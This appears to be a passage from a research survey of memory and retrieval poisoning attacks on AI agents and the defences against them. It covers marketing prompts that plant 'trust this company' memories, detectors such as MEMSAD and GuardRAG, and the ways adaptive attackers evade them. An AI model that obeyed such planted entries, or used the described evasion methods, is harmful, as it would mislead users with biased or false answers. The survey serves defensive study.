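Microsoft (2026) found that companies already try to influence the memory of AI assistants for marketing. They add a button to their website for summarising the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which asks it to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Some came from health and finance businesses, where biased advice could do serious harm, and one came from a security vendor.

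Microsoft describes the technique as already widespread, and ready-made tools make it easy to adopt. The count covers only attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or how many recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft also notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers, so the findings are not evidence that criminals use memory poisoning on a large scale.

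### Controls on what an agent saves

The simplest control is a stricter saving policy. OpenClaw's low write rates for plausible facts suggest that this helps, although OpenClaw and HERMES differ in other ways. An agent can save less without becoming less useful, as Xiong and colleagues found with their driving agent. Torres and colleagues propose a saving policy with three levels of strictness, plus an optional check when the agent retrieves an entry. They report that this greatly reduces GhostWriter's success while making the agent only slightly less useful.

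Source labels mark where a text came from, so that the agent can refuse to save claims from untrusted sources. *Hidden in Memory* tested a simple version that put markers around outside text and told the model not to form memories from it. On GPT-5.5, the write rate fell from 99.8% to 4.6%, and it was 4.8% when the attacker adapted the text to the defence. On GPT-5.4, it fell only from 99.4% to 69.6%, and the adapted attack raised it to 84.0%. A label in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Instructions without markers had the same weakness. The best set cut Kimi K2.6's write rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it to 64.6%.

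Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's source in the memory system, where software could enforce the rule. They did not test this, and it has two foreseeable problems. When a system merges an email with something the user said, it must label the result. Treating every mixed entry as untrusted would be safe but would discard much of what makes memory useful, such as the date of a meeting that someone proposed by email. Labels can also misidentify who is responsible for a text. The prompt behind a summary button reaches the assistant as the user's own message, and MINJA's attacker is a real user.

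Asking the user to confirm each entry would make secret writes harder. It would not protect against MINJA, because the attacker would be the one confirming the entry. Dong and colleagues' shopping agent already saved only the tasks that its user found satisfactory, and the attack still worked. The conditional commands in MPBench also show that a "yes" in the conversation is not safe consent, since the agent may apply it to something the user never saw. A better design would show the exact entry and its source outside the conversation. Even then, a user would have to check a colleague's supposed new address elsewhere, and people asked to confirm every entry would soon click without reading.

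Risk scores avoid these interruptions by blocking only entries that look suspicious, but they miss some poisoned entries and block some harmless ones. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested, PromptArmor, caught 68% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 incoming texts were poisoned, it would catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 harmless texts. It caught only 43% of the attacks that resemble ordinary facts or experiences.

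More specific detectors don't necessarily work on other agents. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for the kind of patient mix-up that MINJA causes, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping agent. When asked to look for risks in general, it caught 123 of the 135 on MIMIC-III but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries.

A stricter threshold can make the agent less useful. Wang and colleagues used a filter that kept the agent from saving entries above a perplexity limit. Lowering the limit from 200 to 75 cut MemPoison's success rate from 88% to 40%, but the agent's accuracy on ordinary queries fell from 86% to 71% because the filter also removed useful memories. Sunil and colleagues had a similar problem with a trust score that combined several signals, including checks on the agent's code. Depending on the threshold, the score could block every entry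 or let subtle attacks through.

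## Detecting poisoned entries by their position and wording

Poisoned entries have to lie close to the queries they target, and many attacks plant several entries that resemble one another. If the attacker has optimised the text against an embedder, it may also contain odd words. Detectors look for these traces when a system saves an entry or after retrieval, before the language model reads the text. Because they do not check whether an entry is true, they can flag legitimate entries that have the same traces, and they will miss poisoned entries that avoid the traces but are still retrieved.

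### Closeness to past queries

MEMSAD, the detector that Gowda developed, checks each new entry before an agent saves it. It compares the entry c with a history H of recent queries and keeps the highest similarity:

s(c) = max over q in H of cos( f(c), f(q) )

To learn which scores are normal, it computes the same score for a set of memories known to be harmless. If these scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, MEMSAD rejects c when

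s(c) > μ + κ · σ

The operator chooses κ, and most of the experiments used 2. If harmless memories have a mean score of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.42 + 2 · 0.08 = 0.58. MEMSAD then rejects an entry whose closest past query has a similarity of 0.71 and accepts one at 0.55. The version used in the experiments averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all queries in the history, so it can also catch entries that are moderately close to many queries.

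This test suits attacks on ordinary questions. AgentPoison's entries should escape it because the uniqueness loss keeps them far from ordinary queries, and Gowda's results support this. MEMSAD caught no AgentPoison entries at any κ from 1 to 3 when the history held ordinary queries, but it caught all of them for κ up to 2.5 when the history held queries containing the trigger. A defender who had such queries would already know the trigger and could search the memory for it as plain text. Still, once an attack has added a few triggered queries to the history, an operator might catch the poisoned entries by scoring the stored entries again, although MEMSAD as designed checks each entry only once.

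Detection was also incomplete for attacks without a trigger. In a memory of 1,000 harmless entries, MEMSAD with κ = 2 caught 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of those from InjecMEM, an attack that plants broadly worded entries in a single interaction. These rates come from only 10 and 15 poisoned entries. In another of the paper's tests, which used five entries, MEMSAD caught 80% of MINJA's.

A simpler detector in the same study averages an entry's similarity to 16 fixed questions. It caught every AgentPoison entry and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. This is surprising if the entries were as isolated as AgentPoison intends, so Gowda's entries were probably less isolated, and easier to detect, than those in the original attack. That would also explain why queries without a trigger sometimes retrieved them.

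A defender might try the opposite test and flag entries that lie unusually far from the rest. Gowda tried this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a set of points, relative to their spread. The test flagged every poisoned entry, but also 96% of the harmless ones, because an agent's memories cover so many subjects that most memories look isolated.

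MEMSAD's false alarms depend on the queries used to set the threshold. In 20 trials with 1,000 harmless entries each, it flagged none. In another test, it flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries even with well-matched queries, which conflicts with the zero in the trials. The rate rose to 37% when only half of the queries matched the memory's subject and to 95% when the queries were random. Harmless memories score low against unrelated queries, so a threshold set with those queries falls below the scores the memories get against real queries. If a user takes up a new subject, the agent could therefore stop saving most things until someone recalibrates the detector.

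The paper's abstract claims that a combination of detectors caught every poisoned entry with no false alarms. The combination rejects an entry if any of three detectors flags it: MEMSAD, the 16-question detector or a watermark check. The watermark is a statistical pattern that the memory system adds to the wording of legitimate entries, so that entries without it can be detected. On MINJA, the other two detectors caught 40% and 7% of poisoned entries. Together they could have caught at most 47%, so the perfect score must depend on the watermark. Gowda acknowledges that the watermark fails when the agent saves entries automatically, which MINJA relies on.

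Catching only some poisoned entries may not help much. Gowda simulated 20 agents that shared a memory with five poisoned entries at the start. With the MEMSAD detector set to κ = 2, the poison still reached all 20 agents, as quickly as without a detector. A stricter setting, κ = 1, stopped the spread completely, but in a separate test it flagged 10% of harmless entries.

### Groups of texts that resemble one another

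A detector that runs after retrieval can compare the retrieved texts with one another. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, studied 900 cases, with 100 questions for each combination of three attacks and three datasets. In 896 of them, the poisoned texts were on average closer to one another than to the clean texts. This is expected, because the poisoned texts for a question argue for the same false answer and, in black-box PoisonedRAG, start with the same sentence.

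GuardRAG uses this pattern as follows:

1. It retrieves twice as many texts as usual (ten instead of five) and drops near-identical copies.
2. It measures the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and finds the largest jump between two successive values. The midpoint of that jump becomes the threshold.
3. It merges texts into groups as long as the average distance between the groups is below the threshold.
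4. It scores every group of at least three texts and removes the one with the highest score.

In one of the paper's examples, five texts contain the false claim that the footballer Peter Schmeichel was voted the world's best defender. Each is 0.32 to 0.36 away from its nearest neighbour, while the other five texts are at least 0.61 away from theirs. The threshold is therefore 0.49, so GuardRAG groups the false texts together and removes them. If the threshold is above 0.702, which is 80% of the average distance between clean texts, GuardRAG forms no groups, because groups that loose would often consist of clean texts.

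The score of a group C is

score(C) = cos( f(q), m ) · log(|C| + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here m is the mean of the group's vectors, |C| is the number of texts in the group, σ is their average distance from m, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is therefore highest for a group that is relevant, large and tight. Suppose one group has five texts, a similarity of 0.80 to the query and an average distance of 0.25. Its score is 0.80 · 1.79 / 0.25, or about 5.7. A second group has three texts, a similarity of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.40, which gives a score of about 2.9. GuardRAG removes the first group because its score is higher, regardless of which group is correct.

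The next table gives the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG when five of the ten retrieved texts were poisoned.

| Language model | Defence | HotpotQA | NQ | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | GuardRAG | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Llama 2 13B | GuardRAG | 6% | 2% | 8% |

In these tests, GuardRAG removed at most 10% of the clean texts. The extra retrieval in the first step mainly improves accuracy. With Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA and three poisoned texts, removing a group from the usual five texts cut the ASR from 76% to 8%, but the system answered only 60% of questions correctly. When GuardRAG started with ten texts, accuracy rose to 86%, because more evidence remained after the removal.

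### Honest agreement and fully poisoned retrieval

Honest texts that agree with one another can form the same kind of group. Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding either near-identical copies or paraphrases of correct passages to stores without poison.

| Store | Clean texts removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 90% |
| With near-identical copies | 27% | 90% |
| With paraphrases | 36% | 72% |

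The copies did little harm, since GuardRAG keeps one of each. The paraphrases differed too much to be removed as duplicates, but they were similar enough to form a group, which GuardRAG then removed. GuardRAG may therefore remove facts that many sources report in their own words, which are often the facts with the best evidence.

Clean and poisoned texts can also end up in the same group. For a question in the study about which county the town of Macungie is in, the system retrieved five texts with the wrong county, four with the right one and an advertisement for flats. The nine texts about the county formed one group, so GuardRAG removed them all and left only the advertisement. The model still gave the right answer, presumably from its training data, but it would have had no evidence on a subject that data didn't cover.

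In the experiments, at most five of the ten retrieved texts were poisoned, whereas AgentPoison aims to fill the whole retrieved set. GuardRAG cannot remove every text in a fully poisoned set. Its threshold is always below the largest nearest-neighbour distance (unless all the distances are equal), so the most isolated text never joins a group. At least one poisoned text therefore stays in the prompt, with no clean text to contradict it.

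Whether this happens to an agent depends on how many entries the attacker planted. Chen and colleagues' driving agent had 20, which could fill even a doubled set if the agent normally retrieved ten or fewer. The health agent had two, and GuardRAG needs at least three before it removes a group. GuardRAG would have its best chance with the question-answering agent, which had four, because a wider search could also bring in ordinary passages. The GuardRAG paper does not test any of these agents.

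### Neighbours and surrounding sentences

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares each retrieved text's neighbours in the store with the question's. It retrieves 20 texts for a question, then uses each of them as a query to retrieve 20 more. A poisoned text that imitates the question should have nearly the same neighbours as the question, in nearly the same order. A clean text usually covers other matters too, so its neighbours should differ.

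BiRD measures the agreement between the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / ( n · (n² − 1) )

In this formula n is the number of texts that appear in both lists, and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. BiRD then divides the text's similarity to the question by 1 − ρ and removes the text if the result exceeds 2.5. For example, a text with a similarity of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.75 scores 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, so BiRD removes it. With a correlation of 0.4 it would score 1.3 and stay. (The paper takes the ranks from the full lists, and the formula can then give values far below −1, although the paper says it cannot. Someone who implements BiRD should first renumber the shared texts from 1 to n, and decide what to do when ρ is exactly 1 and the score has no value.)

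The results vary widely between systems. Gao and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on three datasets with three embedders and three small open models. Without a defence, the ASR was between 75% and 95%. With BiRD, it ranged from 6% for Mistral 7B on NQ to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA.

BiRD also made the systems less accurate when there was no attack. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average over the 27 combinations, and by 22 points at most, from 81% to 59%. The filter probably removes some of the best clean texts, because a passage about exactly the question asked would also share the question's neighbours. Because the filter runs on every query, this loss also affects the majority that are never attacked.

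The paper claims that a threshold chosen on PoisonedRAG's texts also works against a command inserted into the store, an attack BiRD was not tuned for. It supports this claim by comparing BiRD with other defences, but not with the undefended system. Elsewhere it reports that the command succeeded in 26% of tests on the undefended system with each of the three embedders. With BiRD the rates were 22%, 27% and 25%, so BiRD made almost no difference. BiRD looked effective in the comparison because two of the other defences had made the attack more successful.

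*EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the retrieved texts into sentences and keeps those that best match the question as candidates. It then compares the candidates' contexts, meaning the rest of the text each candidate came from. Poisoned texts that a language model wrote from one template have similar contexts, while honest texts that make the same claim tend to have different ones.

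A single poisoned text has no other poisoned text to resemble, so EcoSafeRAG adds bait texts written in the style of known attacks. If a candidate's context falls into the same cluster as the bait, the system removes the whole text. It also removes any text with a sentence extremely close to the question. This rule could catch a text that starts with a copy of the question, as black-box PoisonedRAG's texts do. The paper's prose describes sentences this close to the question as selected for use, but its algorithm discards them.

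Against EcoSafeRAG, PoisonedRAG with five poisoned texts per question succeeded in at most 1% of tests on three language models and three datasets. Unlike BiRD, EcoSafeRAG also raised accuracy when there was no attack, by 7 points on each dataset with Llama 3. The gain probably comes from giving the model a few relevant sentences instead of whole passages, since Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which shorter units of text improved answers. The detection results depend on the bait, and its underlying assumption would fail if an attacker wrote each text in a different style or copied the style of the store's own documents.

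### Odd words and unstable scores

Other detectors, such as perplexity filters, examine a text's wording. These filters often failed against PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, partly for statistical reasons. In Kumar and Sahaym's test on NQ, the filter missed every poisoned text, even though poisoned texts usually had higher perplexity than clean ones.

An invented example shows how poisoned texts can tend to have higher perplexity than clean ones and still escape a perplexity filter. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8 among clean texts, and a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 among poisoned texts. If both follow a bell curve, a random poisoned text scores higher than a random clean one about three times in four. To flag only 1% of clean texts, the filter needs a threshold of about 5.4, which is more than four standard deviations above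 the poisoned texts' mean, so practically none of them reach it. Clean scores vary more because clean stores contain lists, names, formulas and badly scanned pages, which score high, while a language model's prose is uniformly smooth. A lower threshold would catch the poisoned texts but also remove a large share of the store.

Averaging is another weakness, because a few strange words barely change the average over a long passage. GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) instead checks only the tokens that contribute most to a text's similarity to the query, which it finds using the gradient of the similarity score. It hides those tokens and uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from the words on both sides, to estimate how likely the originals were. If they were very unlikely, GMTP treats the text as poisoned.

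Suppose a model gives each of a passage's 90 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.3 and each of its 10 optimised tokens a probability of 0.0001. The geometric mean over the whole passage is about 0.13, compared with 0.3 for a fully ordinary passage, and many clean texts would vary by more than that difference. Over the 10 optimised tokens alone, the mean is 0.0001, which is hard to mistake for normal writing.

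ProGRank tests whether a passage's retrieval score stays stable under slight disturbances. A string optimised against one embedder may rely on a combination of tokens that scores well only under very specific conditions, so its score can drop sharply. A passage that ranks well because of its meaning should keep most of its score.

Both ideas suit attacks that use gradients to search for tokens, such as white-box PoisonedRAG and GASLITE. Attacks without such a search leave less for them to detect. In black-box PoisonedRAG, the tokens that matter most for similarity are the words of a normal question, which are probable in context and match the query as ordinary text would. AgentPoison falls in between because its gradient search also favours probable tokens.

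A language model can also read an entry and judge whether it looks malicious. When Gowda gave GPT-4o-mini 20 poisoned and 50 harmless entries for each of three attacks, it classified all of them correctly. It took about 1.2 seconds per entry, roughly a thousand times as long as MEMSAD. However, the poisoned entries contained explicit commands, such as an instruction to override all safety checks. CorruptRAG's texts better represent entries that state false facts without giving orders, and most of them got past a similar check.

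### What evasion costs the attacker

A detector is most useful if an entry that evades it also becomes harder to retrieve. Gowda proves a result of this kind for the version of MEMSAD that uses only the highest similarity. In that version, the detector's score equals the entry's similarity to its closest past query, so any small shift of the entry's vector that lowers the score also lowers that similarity.

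But retrieval depends on rank, and an entry can lose similarity without losing its rank. With the earlier threshold of 0.58, suppose a poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.62 to its target query and the best honest entry has 0.50. The attacker can rewrite the poisoned entry to lower its similarity to 0.57, so that MEMSAD accepts it and it still ranks first. Evading the detector threatens the entry's rank only where honest entries are close to the threshold, so MEMSAD gives the least protection to questions on which the memory holds little.

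The same problem affects a guarantee in the paper. Gowda states that MEMSAD is certain to catch a poisoned entry if its similarity to the target query exceeds that of the closest harmless reference entry by more than κ · σ plus a calibration error. Suppose the poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.50 and the closest harmless one has 0.20. The gap is 0.30, so with κ · σ = 0.16, the condition holds for any calibration error below 0.14. But MEMSAD still accepts the poisoned entry if no other past query is closer to it, because 0.50 is below the threshold of 0.58. The guarantee needs a further assumption, for example that the closest harmless entry scores at least μ.

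The proof about small shifts also applies to changes in vectors, while an attacker changes words. Gowda tested an attacker who knew MEMSAD's settings and replaced four or five words per entry with synonyms. Retrieval did not get worse, and the paper reports that 80% to 100% of the entries escaped detection. These figures are hard to interpret. If the history held ordinary queries, AgentPoison's 100% does not show that the synonyms helped, because MEMSAD missed those entries even before the substitution. For MINJA, one table gives 80% evasion, but another gives 80% detection after the substitution. The synonyms lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, so they could help only entries that were just above the threshold.

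Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against two attackers who knew how it works. One wrote the five poisoned texts as two groups, of three and two. GuardRAG still removed 99% of them, and the attack success rate was 6%. Since GuardRAG removes only one group per query, the attacker must nearly always have failed to keep the two groups separate.

The other attacker wrote 15 candidate texts and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less alike. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the poisoned texts, and the ASR was 23%. Retrieval fell only slightly, with at least three poisoned texts reaching the top ten for 93% of questions, compared with 100% for the first attacker. On an undefended system, the chosen texts succeeded 77% of the time, about as often as ordinary PoisonedRAG texts. An attacker with more candidates might do better.

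AgentPoison's attacker may have even more freedom, because uniqueness can make up for a lack of compactness. In the circle example, the triggered queries and the poisoned key lay within 0.09 of a point, and the nearest ordinary key was 1.9 from that point. The 0.09 radius could grow to about 0.63, a third of the distance to the ordinary key, with no loss of retrieval. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a region that size has room for many keys more than 0.702 apart, which GuardRAG would not group. But real embedders probably leave smaller gaps, and an attacker cannot place keys freely.

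Gao and colleagues did not test BiRD against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would try to write a text whose neighbours differ from the question's, perhaps by adding material on a second subject. This would also move the text away from the question, but no experiment shows how far it would have to move to evade BiRD.

An attacker could get past EcoSafeRAG's rule about sentences that are too close to the question by leaving out the copied question. How much this hurts retrieval depends on the system. It halved retrieval in Zou and colleagues' tests on NQ but made little difference in Kumar and Sahaym's.

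The simplest way to avoid a detector that looks for groups is to plant fewer texts, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GuardRAG is weak when the system retrieves only a few poisoned ones. Planting fewer texts does not make any of them harder to retrieve, since a text's similarity to the question does not depend on how many others there are. It can weaken the attack at the generation stage, where one PoisonedRAG text is much less effective than five, but CorruptRAG's texts avoid most of that loss.

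## Defences in the model that reads the retrieved text

GuardRAG and MEMSAD filter out poisoned entries before the language model reads them, but both miss some. Other defences are designed to work even when poisoned entries reach the model. They compare the answers that different passages lead to, add correct evidence, or examine the model's internal computations for signs of an attack.

The simplest measure is a warning in the prompt. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, warned models that some passages might be misleading. They tested GPT-4o on questions about current events, with one of the ten retrieved passages poisoned. The warning cut the ASR from 33% to 15% for an injected command, but only from 27% to 24% for a PoisonedRAG passage. On two smaller models, it made almost no difference to either attack. Zhang and colleagues instead told GPT-4 Turbo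 to ignore any instructions in the retrieved texts. On NQ, this cut the ASR of an injected command from 78% to 63%, but the ASR of CorruptRAG's template version stayed at 94%, because that attack uses a false statement and gives the model no instruction to ignore.

### Answering from each passage separately

A normal system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a poisoned passage can discredit the others, as CorruptRAG's does. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, has the model respond to each group separately, and combines the responses. Xiang and colleagues call this isolate-then-aggregate.

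One version combines keywords. With one passage per group, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question k times, each time with a different passage.
2. The system counts how many answers contain each keyword.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count exceeds t, the number of passages that the operator assumes could be poisoned.
4. The model writes the final answer from those keywords.

If no keyword passes, the system uses all the keywords. If every answer was "I don't know", there are no keywords, and the model answers without any passages. A second version combines the next-token probabilities from the groups, one token at a time.

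Suppose someone asks when the library closes on Friday. The correct answer is six, but the attacker wants the system to answer nine. The system retrieves five passages, and each leads to one of the two answers.

| Poisoned passages | Count for "six" | Count for "nine" | Kept if t = 1 | Kept if t = 2 | Kept if t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Six | Six | Six |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Both | Nine | Both (neither passes) |

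With one poisoned passage, the system gives the right answer at every setting. With three, no setting removes "nine", and t = 2 removes the correct answer. A different way of counting would not help, because the system would get the same five answers if nine were correct and two passages were false.

The guarantee comes from the third step. If the operator sets t no lower than the number of poisoned passages, any keyword in more than t answers must have come from at least one clean passage. The rule is useful only if more than t clean passages each support the correct answer on their own. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer for most NQ questions, so t = 2 would often be too strict. The rule also counts passages rather than authors. Source labels could limit each author to one vote, but an attacker might publish under several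 names.

AgentPoison's paper argues that the attack defeats such defences by filling every retrieved place with poisoned entries, but does not test this. The library example supports the argument, since if all five answers were "nine", the defence would have no "six" to choose. The 2025 benchmark seems to contradict it, because RobustRAG roughly halved the ASR of the adapted AgentPoison even though the attack normally filled all five places. But the adapted attack aimed only to produce "I don't know" replies, which RobustRAG discards, so the model can then answer from its own knowledge. Discarding those replies would not help against entries that all recommend the same harmful action.

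Isolation requires the model to generate k answers instead of one and prevents it from combining facts from different passages. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the separate answers on HotpotQA are always "I don't know". One poisoned passage could then do more damage than usual, because it would supply the only keyword. That keyword would fail the count, but the defence would still use it under the rule for cases where no keyword passes. Their results make this less clear, though. Without an attack, RobustRAG with Mistral 7B answered 59% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 51% for the undefended system. The model may have answered many of them from its own knowledge.

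### Adding correct texts to the store

Zou and colleagues' knowledge expansion defence only retrieves more texts. Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger version called correct knowledge expansion. GPT-4o-mini writes five texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, and the operator adds them to the store. They also raised k from 5 to 10. The table shows the ASR with and without this defence, with one poisoned text per question.

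| Attack | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the defence reduces PoisonedRAG's ASR to 1%, but this is true only on HotpotQA.

In the 2025 benchmark, adding five texts with the correct answer cut the ASR of CorruptRAG's template version to 14% on NQ, compared with 80% here. Much of the difference is probably due to k, the number of texts retrieved. The benchmark retrieved five, so the correct texts could fill every place. Here k was ten, so the poisoned text probably stayed in the prompt. Adding correct texts also does not contradict CorruptRAG's claim that such texts are outdated.

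As in the benchmark, the operator would have to know the attacker's questions in advance, so the experiment is more useful as a test of the attacks than as a practical defence.

### Web evidence that changes over time

CorruptRAG's claim is plausible because facts do go out of date. A system that searches the web has to accept real updates and reject false ones. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) designed *RADAR* for this situation. Like RobustRAG, RADAR gets a short answer from each document separately. A second model then scores each pair of answers for agreement (Mᵢⱼ) and contradiction (Cᵢⱼ), both between 0 and 1.

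RADAR treats the documents as points in a graph and decides whether to keep document i (yᵢ = 1) or drop it (yᵢ = 0). It looks for the choice that minimises

E(y) = Σ [ yᵢ · Fᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) · Sᵢ ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ · |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Sᵢ is the penalty for dropping document i, which is high if the document's answer agrees with many others and the document ranked well in the search. Fᵢ is the penalty for keeping it, which is high if its answer contradicts widely shared answers. The last term penalises keeping one document while dropping another that agrees with it. Min-cut, a standard algorithm, finds the exact minimum.

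RADAR finds the exact minimum, but it may still keep the false documents. In the library example, if identical answers agree perfectly and different ones contradict each other completely, the measure of agreement (eigenvector centrality) gives all its weight to the larger group. With three poisoned passages, the two correct ones get S = 0 and F = 1, so RADAR drops them.

What RADAR adds is a memory of its previous answer, which joins the graph as an extra point. Let π be the support the answer had in the previous round and L its average support among the new documents. The updated belief in the old answer is

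π · L / ( π · L + (1 − π) · (1 − L) )

If π = 0.8 and L = 0.4, the belief is 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73. A well-supported answer can therefore survive a round in which most new documents disagree with it. If L falls to 0.1, the belief drops to about 0.31 and RADAR is more likely to drop the answer. RADAR computes a similar score for contradiction. The same arithmetic would protect a false answer that an attacker had established earlier.

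Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested RADAR on 500 questions whose answers change, with 50 web pages per search and DeepSeek as the language model. In the table, the other systems kept all documents from earlier searches, and the attacker's false text ranked first. The ReliabilityRAG filter selects passages that are consistent with one another.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
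|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 26% | 53% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 45% | 34% |
| AstuteRAG | 73% | 48% | 17% |
| InstructRAG | 73% | 53% | 25% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 71% | 54% | 28% |
| RADAR | 74% | 64% | 18% |

RADAR was the most accurate under attack, but other systems beat it on some measures when they, like RADAR, kept only their previous answer. In that setting, InstructRAG answered 83% of questions correctly without an attack, and AstuteRAG cut the ASR of a top-ranked injected command to 8%, compared with 18% for RADAR.

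RADAR needs no access to the language model's internals. The paper's main experiments include one adaptive attack, in which the poisoned text supported an ambiguous answer that named both the correct option and the false one, to avoid a clear contradiction. Its attack success rate was between 5% and 10%, compared with 3% to 11% for the ordinary attack. The questions had fixed answers, so the attack did not test the memory.

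In another test, Chen, Lyu and colleagues replaced half of the agreement and contradiction scores with random ones, and the ASR rose only from 11% to 18%. They conclude that errors in the scores matter little. The small rise could also mean that a later step, which discards answers unlike the rest, provides much of the protection.

### The stealth game and the attention filter

If one passage overrides nine others, the answer must depend on it to an unusual degree. Choudhary and colleagues look for this dependence in the language model's attention weights. They first define stealth by a game:

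1. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves a clean set of passages.
2. The attacker poisons up to a fraction ε of the set, which gives a second version.
3. The defender receives both versions in random order and has to pick the poisoned one.

The defender's advantage is |P(win) − ½|. An attack is perfectly stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can do better than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues' defender picks the set in which attention is spread less evenly as the poisoned one. Against attacks that had fooled the undefended system, it won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. But the game is easier than real detection, because an operator has no clean version of the set to compare it with.

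The Attention-Variance Filter, a practical defence, adds up the attention from the answer to each passage and expresses it as a percentage of the total for all the passages. If the variance of these percentages exceeds a fixed threshold of 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and checks again, until it has removed a fraction ε of the set. With ten passages and ε = 0.1, it removes at most one.

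Suppose one passage gets 28% of the attention and the other nine get 8% each. The variance is (18² + 9 · 2²)/10 = 36, so the filter removes the first passage. If the first passage gets 19% and the others get 9% each, the variance is 9 and the filter keeps all ten. A poisoned passage can take up to about 25% of the attention without being removed when the other nine have equal shares.

The next table gives the ASR on the questions about current events, with one poisoned passage among ten.

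| Language model | Attack | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | Attention filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Command | 88% | 6% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | PoisonedRAG | 17% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Command | 33% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | PoisonedRAG | 27% | 4% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | Command | 50% | 3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | PoisonedRAG | 17% | 3% | 9% |

RobustRAG usually blocked more attacks than the filter, but it was less accurate in 17 of the 30 settings in the study. Using both gave better results than RobustRAG alone in all 18 cases tested.

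The filter was weaker in some other tests. On NQ with the DeepSeek model, it cut the ASR of an injected command only from 33% to 19%. Against CorruptRAG on Llama 2, the ASR fell from 63% to 39% when the filter counted every token in a passage, and to 15% when it counted only the five tokens with the most attention.

The PoisonedRAG results may also be too favourable to the filter, because Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text within each poisoned passage. This made poisoned passages about twice as long as clean ones, and longer passages receive more attention when the filter counts every token. Length cannot fully explain the results, since the filter also worked when it counted only five or ten tokens per passage.

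The filter removed a passage from about 24% of clean sets. This is harmless if other passages contain the same answer, but if only one passage in the set contains it, that passage may get the most attention and be removed. Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that at least two clean passages support the correct answer and that most of the set is clean. The filter also requires access to attention weights, so for GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, they used Mistral 7B as a substitute.

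They also built adaptive attacks that rewrite a poisoned passage to keep the false answer while evening out the attention. Against the filter, these attacks succeeded in 10% to 35% of tests, averaging 22%. The tests used only 20 questions per dataset, mostly ones on which an ordinary attack had already worked. The attacker needed the model's internals and the exact clean passages, and optimising one passage took up to five hours. Even when an attack failed to produce the attacker's answer, the system's answer was often wrong. On NQ with Llama 2, one version produced the attacker's answer in 10% of cases, but the system answered correctly in only 15%.

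### Attention collapse

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found a similar pattern, which they call attention collapse. They divide the attention each document receives by its length, convert the results into shares wᵢ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ wᵢ · log wᵢ

With five documents and equal shares, H is 1.61. If two poisoned documents get 40% each and the others get 10%, 5% and 5%, H falls to 1.26. But if all five documents are poisoned and get equal shares, H is 1.61 again.

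Ren and colleagues' detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier trained on entropy and related measures. They tested it on three sets of questions that require several facts, the kind that RobustRAG handles badly. PoisonedRAG's method produced two of the five documents. The AUC, the chance that D-SCAN rates a poisoned case as more suspicious than a clean one, was between 0.83 and 0.93 (0.5 would be guessing). D-SCAN also detected attacks that had failed to change the answer.

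These figures required ten answers per question. With one answer, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.88, only slightly better than the 0.79 to 0.85 from asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, whether the documents were poisoned. The small model had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all three datasets. Larger models were worse at this task, and Qwen3-30B was close to guessing. D-SCAN needs attention weights and training examples, and Ren and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who tries to spread the attention.

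They also found that the model assigned higher probabilities to its words when it was following poisoned text. A check that flags only uncertain answers would therefore miss these attacks.

### Activations as a sign of poisoned answers

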